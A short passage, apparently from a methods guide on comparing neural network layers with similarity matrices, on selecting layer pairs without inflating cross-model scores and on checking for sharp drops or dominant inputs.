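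Choosing layers from the two within-model matrices alone doesn't inflate the cross-model score. Shuffling a model's inputs leaves its within-model matrix unchanged, as the section on such matrices showed, so the matrix contains no information about which inputs match those of the other model. The researcher still has to correct for picking the best of the 16 layer pairs, or report their average.

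The matrices can also show where one layer doesn't represent others well. If similarity drops sharply between layers 4 and 5, comparing two models with slightly different numbers of layers at "one eighth of the depth" might pair a layer before the drop in one model with a layer after it in the other. A large bright square is a reason to check for dominant inputs or first tokens before computing any cross-model score.
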